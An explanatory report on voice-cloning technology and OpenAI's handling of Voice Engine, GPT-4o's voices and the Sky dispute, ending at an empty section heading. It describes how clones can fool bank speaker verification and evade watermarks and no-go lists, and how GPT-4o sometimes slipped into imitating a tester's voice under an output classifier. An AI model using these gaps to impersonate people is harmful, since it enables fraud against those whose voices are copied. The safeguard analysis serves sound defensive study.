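# OpenAI's 2024 decision to withhold Voice Engine and its 2026 purchase of the voice-cloning startup Weights.gg

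## How software copies a voice

In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that copies a person's voice from 15 seconds of audio, and said it would preview the model but not release it widely. In early 2026 it bought Weights.gg, a startup of about six people whose users had shared clones of the voices of Taylor Swift, Samuel L. Jackson and Donald Trump. The Decoder's *OpenAI bought a voice cloning startup famous for celebrity imitations* (2026) relays the news from a New York Times report that cited two anonymous sources. Whether the purchase fits what OpenAI had said depends partly on what it promised and partly on the technology, because a company can control some kinds of voice cloning much more easily than others.

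Voice cloning means making synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. It can be done with text-to-speech software, which turns text into speech, or with voice conversion software, which changes a recording so that someone else seems to be speaking the same words or singing the same song.

Researchers disagree about what counts as voice cloning. In their survey *Voice Cloning*, Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) define it as copying a specific person's voice with a text-to-speech system, which excludes voice conversion. Other researchers they cite include any technology that imitates a speaker. The broader definition fits this report better because it covers both Voice Engine, a text-to-speech model, and the files that Weights.gg's users traded, which were voice converters built with retrieval-based voice conversion.

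Azzuni and El Saddik describe a typical text-to-speech system as having three parts. The first determines how to read the text aloud, turning "$4.8M" into "four point eight million dollars". The second, the acoustic model, sets the rhythm, stress and intonation of the speech, as well as its timbre, the quality that makes one person's voice different from another's. The third, the vocoder, produces the waveform that a loudspeaker plays. Cloning mostly involves changing what happens in the acoustic model.

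In voice conversion, a performer supplies the timing and melody, and the software changes only the timbre. This makes it well suited to putting a famous singer's voice on somebody else's song. Text-to-speech needs no performer, so one person can produce as much speech as they like by typing.

### Training on a speaker, or copying from one sample

One way to copy a particular voice is fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model that can already speak and trains it further on recordings of one person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *E2E-VGuard* that this requires a few minutes of speech and usually produces a closer likeness than copying from a single clip.

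Copying a voice has become quick. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish text-to-speech service for telephone assistants that learns a person's voice from one to five minutes of speech. The service trains an adapter, a small file of extra weights added to a shared model, rather than retraining the whole model. This takes about two minutes on one data-centre chip. Anyone with the adapter and the shared model can then generate new speech in that person's voice.

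Zero-shot cloning copies a voice from one short sample without training the model on that voice. The model takes the sample as input alongside the text, and its weights don't change. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) reports that three seconds of audio can be enough.

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent zero-shot system. A user supplies a recording and a sentence to speak. A network called a speaker encoder reduces the recording to a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the voice and, as far as possible, not the words. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested six purpose-built encoders, which produce between 192 and 512 numbers per recording. The encoders' developers trained them on large collections of speech labelled by speaker, so that clips of the same person give more similar lists than clips of different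 people.

The sentence, meanwhile, goes to a language model much like the ones behind chatbots, except that it predicts small units of sound. It produces 12.5 units for each second of speech, choosing each from 59,049 possibilities. These units carry the content and much of the delivery.

A second network then fills in the detail. It starts with random noise and adjusts it step by step into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. The language model's internal state, the spectrogram of the user's sample, and the speaker embedding guide the adjustments so that the audio fits both the sentence and the voice. A vocoder turns the finished spectrogram into a waveform.

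Some zero-shot systems have no separate speaker encoder and work from the sample directly, roughly as a chatbot picks up a style from an example in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested three of these, including the open-source F5-TTS. How a model uses the sample can matter a good deal. Saygili and colleagues at first had their model treat the new speech as a continuation of the customer's sample, and it skipped 21.9% of the words. When they used the sample only to set the voice, it skipped only 1.7%, without losing any likeness.

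### Scoring the likeness

Embeddings also give researchers a way to measure how good a copy is. They run the clone and a real recording of the person through the same speaker encoder and compare the two lists of numbers. The usual measure, speaker similarity, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

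Suppose an encoder described each voice with only three numbers, and gave a = (1, 2, 2) for the real recording and b = (2, 1, 2) for the clone. Multiplying the matching numbers gives 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Each list has length √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. A third voice, c = (2, 1, −2), would score (2 + 2 − 4)/9 = 0 against the real recording. Doubling every number in b would leave its score at 0.89, because the cosine depends on a list's direction, not its length. Scores range from −1 to 1.

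In tests by Saygili and colleagues, a different person's voice scored 0.20 against the target, while zero-shot clones averaged about 0.65 and trained clones about 0.77. The service treats any score of 0.45 or higher as the same speaker.

In the same tests, similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, but the speech itself began to deteriorate with a full minute. The 15-second sample Voice Engine uses is within the range where this system worked well, though the best length surely varies from model to model.

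Even two real recordings of the same person score below 1, so a score of 0.77 doesn't mean "77% the same person". On a standard English test that Xiang and colleagues report, real recordings scored 0.734 against other recordings of the same speaker, while the new system's clones scored 0.762. The clones therefore matched the sample more closely than the speaker's own recordings did. This can happen because a clone imitates one particular clip, while a person's voice shifts with mood, microphone and sentence. The developers also rewarded the system for high similarity during the last stage of training, which may explain part of the result.

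Similarity scores also depend heavily on the encoder, so a score means little unless the encoder is named. For *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (2026), Yang, Sun and colleagues cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin with three commercial services. The same clones averaged about 0.58 on one encoder and 0.90 on another. The encoder can even change which system ranks higher. A rival beat the system of Xiang and colleagues on one encoder (0.786 to 0.762) but lost to it on another (0.771 to 0.815).

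Scores also don't always match what people hear. When Yang and colleagues added 20 speakers with heavy regional accents, 67 listeners found that these speakers' clones resembled the originals less than the standard speakers' clones did. The embeddings showed no such gap once the researchers accounted for the normal variation in each person's speech. Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, which suggests that the software had removed some of the accent, and with it part of what made the person recognisable.

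### Speaker verification, bank logins and watermarks

Speaker verification software decides whether two recordings come from the same person, usually by checking whether their similarity is above a set threshold. Some banks use it as a login. The customer records a sample once, and the system later compares a caller's voice with it. Tang and Groh expect that a bank system trained only on speaker labels would probably accept a clone of the customer's voice as the customer.

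Tang and Groh's measurements also suggest that a cloned voice can fool speaker-verification software. They label a clone as the same speaker as its source, so a low error rate means that the verifier nearly always takes the clone for the person. On real recordings, the four best verifiers they tested had error rates of 1.5% to 1.9%, at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. On pairs that included a clone, the rates were 3.0% to 4.6%. Tang and Groh did not test any bank's actual system, and a bank can add separate checks for synthetic audio.

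The same technique looks shakier for spotting whose voice somebody has cloned. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, built a database of 1,168 Japanese voice actors and tried to match clones against it. With a general-purpose English encoder, 32% of the clones that a voice-conversion program made of these actors fell below the threshold, and the system missed them. At the same threshold, roughly half the clones of people outside the database matched an innocent actor. A lower threshold would catch more of the first group and wrongly match more of the second. (Kato had set the threshold on real speech and clones score lower, which probably explains much of the difference from Tang and Groh's results.)

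This matters especially for a safeguard called the no-go voice list, a list of prominent people's voices that a system should detect and refuse to imitate. A system using such a list has to solve Kato's matching problem. An encoder trained on Japanese voice actors reduced wrongful matches to between 1.5% and 10%. Voice actors may be harder to tell apart than politicians and pop stars, because their trained voices are similar and each actor performs in many styles, but Kato did not test politicians or pop stars.

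A watermark is a hidden signal in generated audio that lets someone with the right detector trace where the audio came from. *TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent methods train two networks together, one to embed the signal and one to find it. Hiding a signal in sound is hard because routine steps such as MP3 compression alter the waveform and people readily notice artefacts. A watermark can link a clip to the tool that made it, but it does not show whether the speaker agreed to have their voice copied.

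### Hosted services and downloaded files

How many of these safeguards a company can apply depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on the company's computers, and every request passes through them. The company can therefore ask for proof of consent, compare the sample with a list, refuse a request, watermark the output, keep a log and close an account.

Before the service run by Saygili and colleagues trains a voice, the speaker must read a random sentence aloud within 15 minutes. Software confirms that the words are right and that the voice matches the uploaded recordings. In a test with 13 speakers, the check rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of mismatched pairs. The service also refuses to synthesise any sentence it is currently using as a challenge, so a cheat can't fake the reading with the service's own zero-shot feature, though a clone from another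 company's software might still get through.

For zero-shot clones, though, the same service requires only the user's statement that the speaker consented. It doesn't yet watermark its audio, and it has no rule for public figures beyond this requirement. A host can check every request, but doing so is a business decision.

A company no longer controls that decision once people have downloaded its model. Liu and colleagues released Voxtral TTS as open weights, so anyone can download the model file and run it on their own machine. The licence forbids commercial use but can't physically prevent it. Running such software doesn't take much skill either. Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-SoVITS, an open-source cloning program with a web interface. It automatically transcribes a person's recordings using Whisper, a tool released by OpenAI, and then trains on them.

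Once the file is out, its publisher can take down the download page but cannot delete the copies or see the samples and text that users put in. The watermark is usually lost too, since new audio from a leaked model carries none, as Yue and colleagues point out. They propose a test that an owner can use to show that a suspicious online service is running a stolen model. The owner sends the service a specially altered clip, which makes the stolen model answer in a voice the owner chose in advance. The test worked in 96.4% of queries on average, with false alarms in 5.8%, and its results could help in court.

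People can also try to protect their recordings before publishing them. Zhang and colleagues add faint noise that disrupts cloning software. This cut the average similarity of the clones from 0.689 to 0.203 on three commercial services. Yue and colleagues report that a newer clean-up tool largely defeats this type of protection. Such protection also comes too late for a celebrity with decades of clean audio online.

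Zero-shot and trained cloning can both run on a company's servers or on a private computer, but only trained cloning needs a stored copy of the target's voice. A zero-shot model copies a voice when a user gives it a sample, so a company hosting the model can ask for consent or refuse at that point. In trained cloning, the stored copy is a voice model, the kind of file that people shared on Weights.gg. It is trained on one person's recordings and converts other audio into that person's voice. The site can vet the file before it goes up and delete it later, but anyone who downloaded it in between can keep using the voice without the site or the recordings.

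## Voice Engine and the decision to withhold it, 2022 to June 2024

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine, a zero-shot text-to-speech model, in late 2022. Customers could use the model only through OpenAI's own services, so the company could decide whose voices it would copy. Over the next eighteen months OpenAI put Voice Engine into several products but let only a few outside organisations supply a voice of their own. Most of what is public about the model comes from two OpenAI blog posts, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (29 March 2024) and *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (7 June 2024).

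### From prototype to product

OpenAI began by testing the model internally on a mix of public and private voice samples. It says it used the results only for these tests, not to train the models behind its products. From the summer of 2023, it demonstrated the prototype to senior policymakers around the world. In *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear*, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, describes what was probably one of these demonstrations. She read a paragraph aloud at a small meeting and soon heard her own voice from the loudspeakers, very convincingly saying things she had never said.

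OpenAI first used Voice Engine publicly on 25 September 2023, when it announced spoken conversations with its chatbot in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023). Subscribers could choose among five preset voices that imitated hired voice actors. OpenAI had begun casting the actors in May, with help from talent agencies and casting directors.

In that announcement, OpenAI made the same argument it would make about Voice Engine six months later. The company warned that people could use the technology to impersonate public figures or commit fraud, and gave this as its reason for limiting the model to voice chat using the voices of actors it had worked with directly.

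It did allow at least one other use. Spotify was testing the same technology to translate podcasts into other languages in the hosts' own voices. The hosts included Dax Shepard, Lex Fridman and Bill Simmons, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Release Of Voice Cloning Tool, Amid Election Concerns* (2024). So OpenAI's model was cloning well-known people, with their cooperation, half a year before the company announced it by name. (The June 2024 post leaves Spotify out of the model's history and describes the September launch as being for voice chat only.)

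On 6 November 2023 OpenAI added text-to-speech to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Developers could choose among six preset voices and paid $0.015 per 1,000 characters of text.

### How the model copies a voice

OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts. The model learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a given transcript, taking into account differences in voice, accent and speaking style. A model trained this way on recordings of enough people learns how voices vary as well as how words sound, so it can make a good guess at how someone new would say a sentence they never recorded.

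Voice Engine uses diffusion to turn text and a 15-second voice sample into speech. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step, much as the system of Xiang and colleagues does, though OpenAI's description does not include a language model that first chooses units of sound. OpenAI does not fine-tune the model for each speaker.

OpenAI published few numbers about Voice Engine. It called the model small without giving its size and reported no similarity scores, so most people could judge the clones only by listening to the demos. According to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* (2024), Jeff Harris, who led the product at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the company had trained the model on "a mix of licensed and publicly available data" and that it discarded users' 15-second clips after each request.

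In its June post, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, OpenAI also revealed that it had made each of the API's six preset voices from a 15-second recording of an actor. This surprised the software developer Simon Willison (2024), who had assumed the company trained its main voices on much longer recordings.

Voice Engine uses the same process to produce a preset voice and a clone of any other person's voice, and only the sample recording differs. To offer voice cloning to the public, OpenAI therefore only had to let customers upload a recording and decide what checks to make when they did.

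### The partners and the patient

In late 2023, OpenAI began privately testing custom voices with selected partners. A spokesperson told The Japan Times (2024) that about 10 developers had access by the time of the announcement. The March post describes the work of five organisations.

Three of them mainly needed a wider choice of voices or languages. Age of Learning, an education company, used Voice Engine to record scripted lessons and combined it with the language model GPT-4 to answer pupils in real time. Dimagi, which makes tools for community health workers, used the same combination to give feedback in workers' own languages, including Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Users of Livox, which makes communication software for people with disabilities, could pick a voice that suited them and keep it when they switched languages.

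The other two needed to copy a particular person's voice. HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice and accent, so a French speaker's clone spoke English with a French accent.

The fifth partner was Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island. O'Brien (2024), in *Meet the 21-year-old woman who lost her voice to disease*, reports that its patient Alexis Bogan had lost her fluent speech after a ten-hour operation to remove a brain tumour. Her doctors took 15 seconds from a video about making pasta salad that she had recorded for a high school project. They used such a short clip partly because kitchen noises spoiled other parts of the recording, and partly to test whether it would be enough, since a future patient might have only an old voicemail.

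In April 2024 they gave Bogan a phone app that only she could use. She typed what she wanted to say and the app spoke it in her teenage voice. She soon used it about 40 times a day, to order coffee, ask for things in shops and talk to her father, who has hearing loss. The app sometimes mispronounced a word or missed an intonation. When she typed "ha ha ha ha", expecting something robotic, it sounded like her old laugh.

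Bogan's case shows a benefit of voice cloning that a ban would have prevented. It is weak evidence about the balance of good and bad uses if anyone could use the tool, because OpenAI had looked for promising medical uses, approached the doctors itself, and chosen which examples to publish. Voice Engine was also not the only way to help such patients, since the startup ElevenLabs and others had tested similar technology with people who had lost their speech.

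### The robocall in President Biden's voice

While OpenAI's partners were testing Voice Engine, somebody used a rival's software for the kind of impersonation that OpenAI had warned about. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a recorded call that sounded like President Joe Biden and urged them to "save" their vote for November. The state's attorney general pointed out the next day, in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), that people who vote in the primary can also vote in the general election.

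The caller ID was also false, showing the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The monitoring service Nomorobo put the total at 5,000 to 25,000 calls, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Investigators traced the calls to Life Corporation, a Texas company, and the phone provider Lingo Telecom.

Steven Kramer was behind the calls. He was a political consultant for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the nomination. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that Kramer admitted devising the scheme without Phillips's knowledge. Nover writes in *That robot sounds just like you* that Kramer also said it cost only $150 to make the fake with ElevenLabs technology.

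The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, ruled unanimously in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That law restricts calls that use artificial or prerecorded voices. The FCC adopted the ruling on 2 February and released it on 8 February, with immediate effect, and said it would give state attorneys general new tools against voice-cloning scams (FCC, 2024).

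After the FCC's ruling, robocalls could still legally use AI-generated voices if they met the restrictions that already applied to other artificial voices. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, therefore disputes the FCC's press release and many headlines, which said the ruling had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. The ruling applied to calls rather than cloning software, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing Voice Engine.

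Punishing the people involved took longer, and the results were mixed. On 23 May 2024 the state announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate against Kramer, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). Lingo agreed in August to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September, but under the Truth in Caller ID Act, a law about falsified phone numbers. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that a jury acquitted him of every criminal charge in June 2025, although he had admitted orchestrating the calls.

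Most of this had not yet happened when OpenAI made its announcement, but the call was recent, and India, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union were all due to hold elections that year. In February OpenAI and 19 other technology companies had promised to act against the use of AI to disrupt elections. On 28 March, the day before OpenAI published its post, New Hampshire's legislature passed a bill requiring political advertisements to disclose their use of AI.

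### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned a somewhat larger release, saying at a press briefing earlier in March that up to 100 developers would get the tool through an application process. A spokesperson told The Japan Times that the company scaled this back after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. In its March post, OpenAI wrote that it was choosing "to preview but not widely release this technology at this time".

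"This technology" could easily mislead a reader here, because the public had been listening to Voice Engine for six months. OpenAI was withholding the option for customers to supply the voice. By the end of March 2024 people had encountered the model in these ways:

| Use | Start | Whose voice | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT voice chat | September 2023 | Five presets, from hired actors | Paying subscribers at launch |
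| Spotify podcast translation | September 2023 | Podcast hosts taking part | Spotify, as a pilot |
| Text-to-speech API | November 2023 | Six presets, from hired actors | Developers |
| Custom-voice tests | Late 2023 | Speakers chosen by partners, with consent | About 10 developers |

OpenAI did not offer other customers a way to copy their own voices. *Text to speech*, its guide for developers, included a question about doing so, with the answer "No, this is not something we support." OpenAI kept that answer in the guide into January 2025, but by the end of that year it was offering the feature to approved businesses.

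OpenAI showed signs of commercial plans in March 2024. It applied to register "Voice Engine" as a trademark on 19 March, and the Associated Press inferred that the company probably wanted to sell speech recognition and a digital voice assistant (*OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice*, Fortune, 2024). TechCrunch estimated that Voice Engine would cost about $1 per hour of speech, according to Slator. OpenAI already charged a similar price for preset voices. At 150 words a minute and six characters a word, an hour of speech takes 54,000 characters, which cost 81 cents through the API.

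### Rules for partners, and conditions for a wider release

The March post contains three sets of proposals, which have different force. The first consists of rules that the partners testing custom voices had already accepted:

- They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right to do so.
- They had to obtain explicit and informed consent from the original speaker.
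- They could not build ways for individual users to create their own voices.
- They had to tell listeners clearly that the voices were AI-generated.

OpenAI added two measures of its own. It watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

The rule against letting individual users create voices was the strictest of the four. Without it, one approved partner could have offered voice cloning to millions of people through a website. OpenAI did not explain how the rule applied to a company like HeyGen, whose customers wanted translated videos to keep their speakers' voices. Presumably HeyGen could copy those voices itself for the businesses it worked with, but could not offer the public a tool to do it.

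Harris told O'Brien in May that OpenAI also wanted to keep Voice Engine out of "political contexts" and to make sure that speakers kept consenting for as long as anyone used their voices. He gave both aims as reasons for keeping the group of users so small.

The second set concerned a future release. OpenAI wrote that "any broad deployment of synthetic voice technology" should come with two safeguards:

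- a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice to the service;
- a no-go voice list to block imitations of prominent figures.

The partner rules required partners to obtain consent but included neither of these measures. With the first, the product itself would confirm consent instead of relying on a contract. Harris said OpenAI's next step was to develop such a tool so that users could copy only their own voices.

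Harris also recognized that a patient like Bogan, who lost her speech suddenly, may be unable to pass a test that requires her to speak. For such cases he wanted to give trusted medical providers "a little bit more unfettered access". This exception would again depend on OpenAI choosing its customers well, so the software check could not entirely replace the contract.

The no-go list was vaguer. OpenAI didn't say who would count as prominent, how similar a voice would have to be, or what should happen to an ordinary person who sounds like a senator. These choices affect how well a list works, especially given the trade-off Kato found between missed clones and wrongful matches.

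In the third set, OpenAI urged four steps on society at large:

- phasing out voice-based authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information;
- exploring policies to protect the use of people's voices in AI;
- teaching the public what AI can and cannot do, including that it can produce deceptive content;
- speeding up the development and adoption of ways to trace where audio and video come from.

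OpenAI didn't make its own release conditional on any of these steps. Most were for banks, governments and other companies to take, and they would have been sensible even if OpenAI had deleted Voice Engine, since competitors were selling similar software.

OpenAI wanted banks to stop accepting voices as proof of identity, which is slightly at odds with its proposal to use "voice authentication" to protect people from cloning. A cloning service can make its check stricter than a bank's by asking the speaker to read a new sentence, but a clone made with another company's software might still pass the check.

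### What the company left open

OpenAI declined to release the model widely "at this time" but left open a later release. It said the partner tests and public discussion would help it decide "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale". It set no date for that decision and did not say what results would settle it.

OpenAI said it believed the two safeguards should accompany a broad release, and it framed this as a general principle for the industry. A reader could reasonably expect the company to follow its own principle, but it never defined "broad". A service for a few hundred approved businesses might or might not qualify. The safeguards would apply most clearly if OpenAI let anyone with an account upload a voice.

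OpenAI had decided to limit who could use one feature of a model that it was already selling in another form. It had not decided to leave the voice-cloning business, and it did not say it would stop improving the technology. In the March post, it called Voice Engine part of a "commitment to understand the technical frontier", and in both posts it described the small tests as a way to develop safeguards and find good uses.

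### Praise and doubt

Some experts approved of the decision. Andrew Grotto, a security fellow at Stanford who had worked on cybersecurity policy in the Obama and Trump administrations, said OpenAI was "doing the right thing" by waiting until there were more guardrails against abuse (Wright, 2024, *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI's Voice Engine*). Willison, who had made voice clones with ElevenLabs, called the company "understandably cautious".

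Existing services such as ElevenLabs could already imitate real people, as the Biden call had shown. Wright's article claimed they could not, which made the decision look more consequential than it was. According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, ElevenLabs and Play.ht already offered clones of similar quality, though these often needed more audio and tuning. The newsletter also asked readers whether they believed OpenAI's claim that 15 seconds of audio was enough. Bogan's doctors later gave some independent support for that claim, at least for one voice.

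Rivals were already selling voice cloning, and Nover thought OpenAI's announcement felt "less like a product launch and more like a warning shot". OpenAI's own words support this reading, since it said it wanted people to understand where the technology was going even if it never released the model widely. The trademark application suggests a commercial motive as well. OpenAI may have sincerely wanted to warn the public and also to be known for having a good version of the technology, and the evidence from 2024 can't establish how much each motive counted.

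Schaake's more basic objection was that OpenAI didn't need a limited test to understand the risks, because criminals had already demonstrated them. They had imitated the president and phoned parents in what sounded like their children's voices to ask for money. She wanted such models assessed independently, under rules that applied equally to cautious companies and those moving faster, because one of the faster companies would eventually release a similar tool anyway.

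Her criticism is strong against OpenAI's claim that it would learn about misuse from the preview, because ten vetted partners who have all agreed to obtain consent can't reveal much about what a fraudster would do. The partners could show, for example, whether hospitals can work with OpenAI's consent rules and whether 15 seconds of audio is enough for a patient with no better recording. But OpenAI would be judging the results of its own test, and it had not said what result would lead it to withhold the model.

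The June post added technical detail but no outside assessment. It repeated the requirements for consent and disclosure and again mentioned watermarking and monitoring, but it did not mention the speaker check or the no-go list. OpenAI wrote that Voice Engine was "not widely available yet". By then the company had a newer model, GPT-4o, which could produce speech directly. OpenAI said it would apply the same caution to GPT-4o by limiting the general release to preset voices from professional actors.

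## GPT-4o, preset voices and the Sky dispute, May to August 2024

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that takes in and produces speech without a separate text-to-speech program. OpenAI had kept the public from cloning voices with Voice Engine by not letting them upload recordings. That wouldn't be enough for GPT-4o, because anyone who talks to it gives it a sample of their voice.

### One network for listening and speaking

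According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), ChatGPT's original voice feature chained three models together. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. The chain was slow and lost information at each step, including the sound of the user's voice. The third model had only the text of the reply and a preset voice, so it could not have imitated the user even by accident.

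GPT-4o takes in speech and produces a spoken reply using a single neural network. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a report on the model's risks and safeguards dated 8 August 2024, gives the model's average response time to speech as 320 milliseconds, about as fast as a person in conversation. The model is autoregressive, which means it generates its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it.

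OpenAI trained GPT-4o to speak in the voice of a sample placed in the system message, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first words. This is close to zero-shot cloning, with a hired actor as the target. But during a spoken conversation, the model's input also includes the user's speech, and the model can copy that voice instead.

In testing, OpenAI observed "rare instances" when GPT-4o unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's. In one clip, which The Decoder describes, the model shouted "No!" and then continued the sentence in a voice resembling the tester's. OpenAI had given versions of the model to more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, between March and June 2024. It didn't publish how often the model imitated users' voices or fully explain why it happened.

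One likely reason is that speakers take turns in recorded conversations, so a model that predicts how audio continues may sometimes continue in the user's voice. Futurism suggested that noise in the user's audio could trigger this, and compared it to prompt injection, in which material slipped into a model's input overrides its instructions.

OpenAI also considered deliberate misuse, writing that letting people upload a clip of someone and ask GPT-4o to speak in that person's voice would carry risks very similar to those of Voice Engine. Willison (2024) concluded that the underlying model could evidently produce "almost any voice imaginable" and that OpenAI had locked this ability down.

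Meanwhile, OpenAI was using Voice Engine to turn written test questions for GPT-4o into speech, so it did not have to record them. To check whether GPT-4o treated all speakers alike, OpenAI also had Voice Engine speak questions in voices based on 27 samples it had collected from English speakers in a wide range of countries.

### Checking the output against the preset voice

To keep GPT-4o to its preset voices, OpenAI trained it on examples of good spoken replies, all in the voice of the supplied sample. OpenAI also used a classifier, a separate program that checks the audio as GPT-4o generates it. If the speaker doesn't match the preset the user chose, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends.

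This is easier than enforcing a no-go voice list, because the classifier only has to compare the audio with one known voice and treat any mismatch as a failure.

OpenAI reported two figures for the classifier:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = correct alarms / all real departures from the preset voice

The classifier caught every departure in the test, for a recall of 1.0 in every language. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. If the English test contained 96 departures, the classifier would have flagged 100 clips, four of them wrongly. The test included other preset voices, clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings.

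How strongly a recall of 1.0 supports the classifier's reliability depends on the number of clips tested, which OpenAI didn't give. If the test had included 300 deviations, a classifier that misses 1% of them would still have had about a 5% chance of catching them all. OpenAI also claimed only that the classifier catches "meaningful" deviations and didn't define the word, so it is unclear whether a voice that drifts halfway from the actor's to the user's would count.

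Precision in real use is even harder to predict from a test, because it depends on how common departures are. If half the test clips were departures, a precision of 0.96 would mean false alarms on about 4% of the normal clips. If only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a departure, the same classifier would raise about 40 false alarms for each correct one, and its precision would fall to roughly 2%. OpenAI is unlikely to have launched a product that wrongly ended 4% of normal conversations, so the real rate of false alarms was probably much lower. It did admit that it was ending more non-English conversations than necessary, a bigger difference between languages than one would expect from precision scores of 0.96 and 0.95.

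Software also needs some audio before it can classify a voice, so a user might hear a moment of the imitation before the block takes effect. OpenAI mainly assessed the risks of the ChatGPT app, and outside testing of GPT-4o through the API was still going on when OpenAI published the card.

Futurism quoted one reader of the card who thought the protection was strong enough to stop anyone from tricking the model into using an unapproved voice. That seems a fair reading of the results, though they come from OpenAI's tests of its own classifier.

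These figures describe GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to GPT-Live, a newer family of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. The *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) gives no precision or recall for a voice classifier. It reports that people inside and outside OpenAI tried to misuse the models with the system-level protections off, and that the models already complied with OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation "by default".

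If that result holds up, it improves on GPT-4o, which still had a known weakness for unintended imitation and relied on the classifier to catch it. But OpenAI did not report the number of attempts or failures, so outsiders have less evidence to judge it by than they had in 2024. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has a separate card for the newer GPT-Live-1.1.

### Scarlett Johansson's complaint

The classifier checks whether GPT-4o is using an approved voice, but not whether that voice sounds like somebody else. When OpenAI published the figures, it was already in a dispute over whether Sky, one of the five preset voices in ChatGPT since September 2023, did so. OpenAI had used Sky to demonstrate GPT-4o on 13 May, and many people thought it sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson.

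They were thinking of Johansson's role in the 2013 film *Her*, in which she voices a computer operating system that a lonely man falls in love with. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it his favourite film about AI, and on the day of the demonstration he posted the single word "her" on X.

NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) reports Johansson's account. Altman had asked her about nine months earlier to license her voice for ChatGPT because he thought it would be "comforting to people" uneasy about AI. She declined for personal reasons. Two days before the demonstration, he contacted her team and asked her to reconsider, but OpenAI presented the product before she and Altman could speak. She then heard a voice "so eerily similar to mine" that her closest friends and news outlets couldn't tell the difference.

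OpenAI gave its account in *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), first posted on 19 May and expanded three days later. Its casting team put out a call on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. The team narrowed these to 14 actors, OpenAI picked five, and the five recorded in San Francisco in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September, after Sky had been recorded, and offered her a place as a sixth voice. OpenAI added Sky to ChatGPT two weeks later.

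Johansson's and OpenAI's accounts agree about most of the contacts and differ mainly over what they meant. OpenAI dates Altman's second approach to 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration, while Johansson puts it two days before. OpenAI describes that approach as an invitation to become an additional voice in the future. To Johansson, the approaches suggested that Altman had wanted her voice and had tried to get it without her. OpenAI says Sky could not have been a substitute for her because the company had cast Sky before Altman approached her.

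Johansson's lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made the voice. OpenAI had been in talks with her team since 15 May when it paused Sky on 19 May. Altman said the company did this "out of respect for Ms. Johansson", apologised for not communicating better, and denied that it had ever meant Sky to resemble her. According to The Week's *Johansson deplores 'eerily similar' ChatGPT voice*, Johansson said OpenAI had "reluctantly agreed" to take the voice down once her lawyers became involved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that she also threatened legal action.

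### What reporters and voice analysts found

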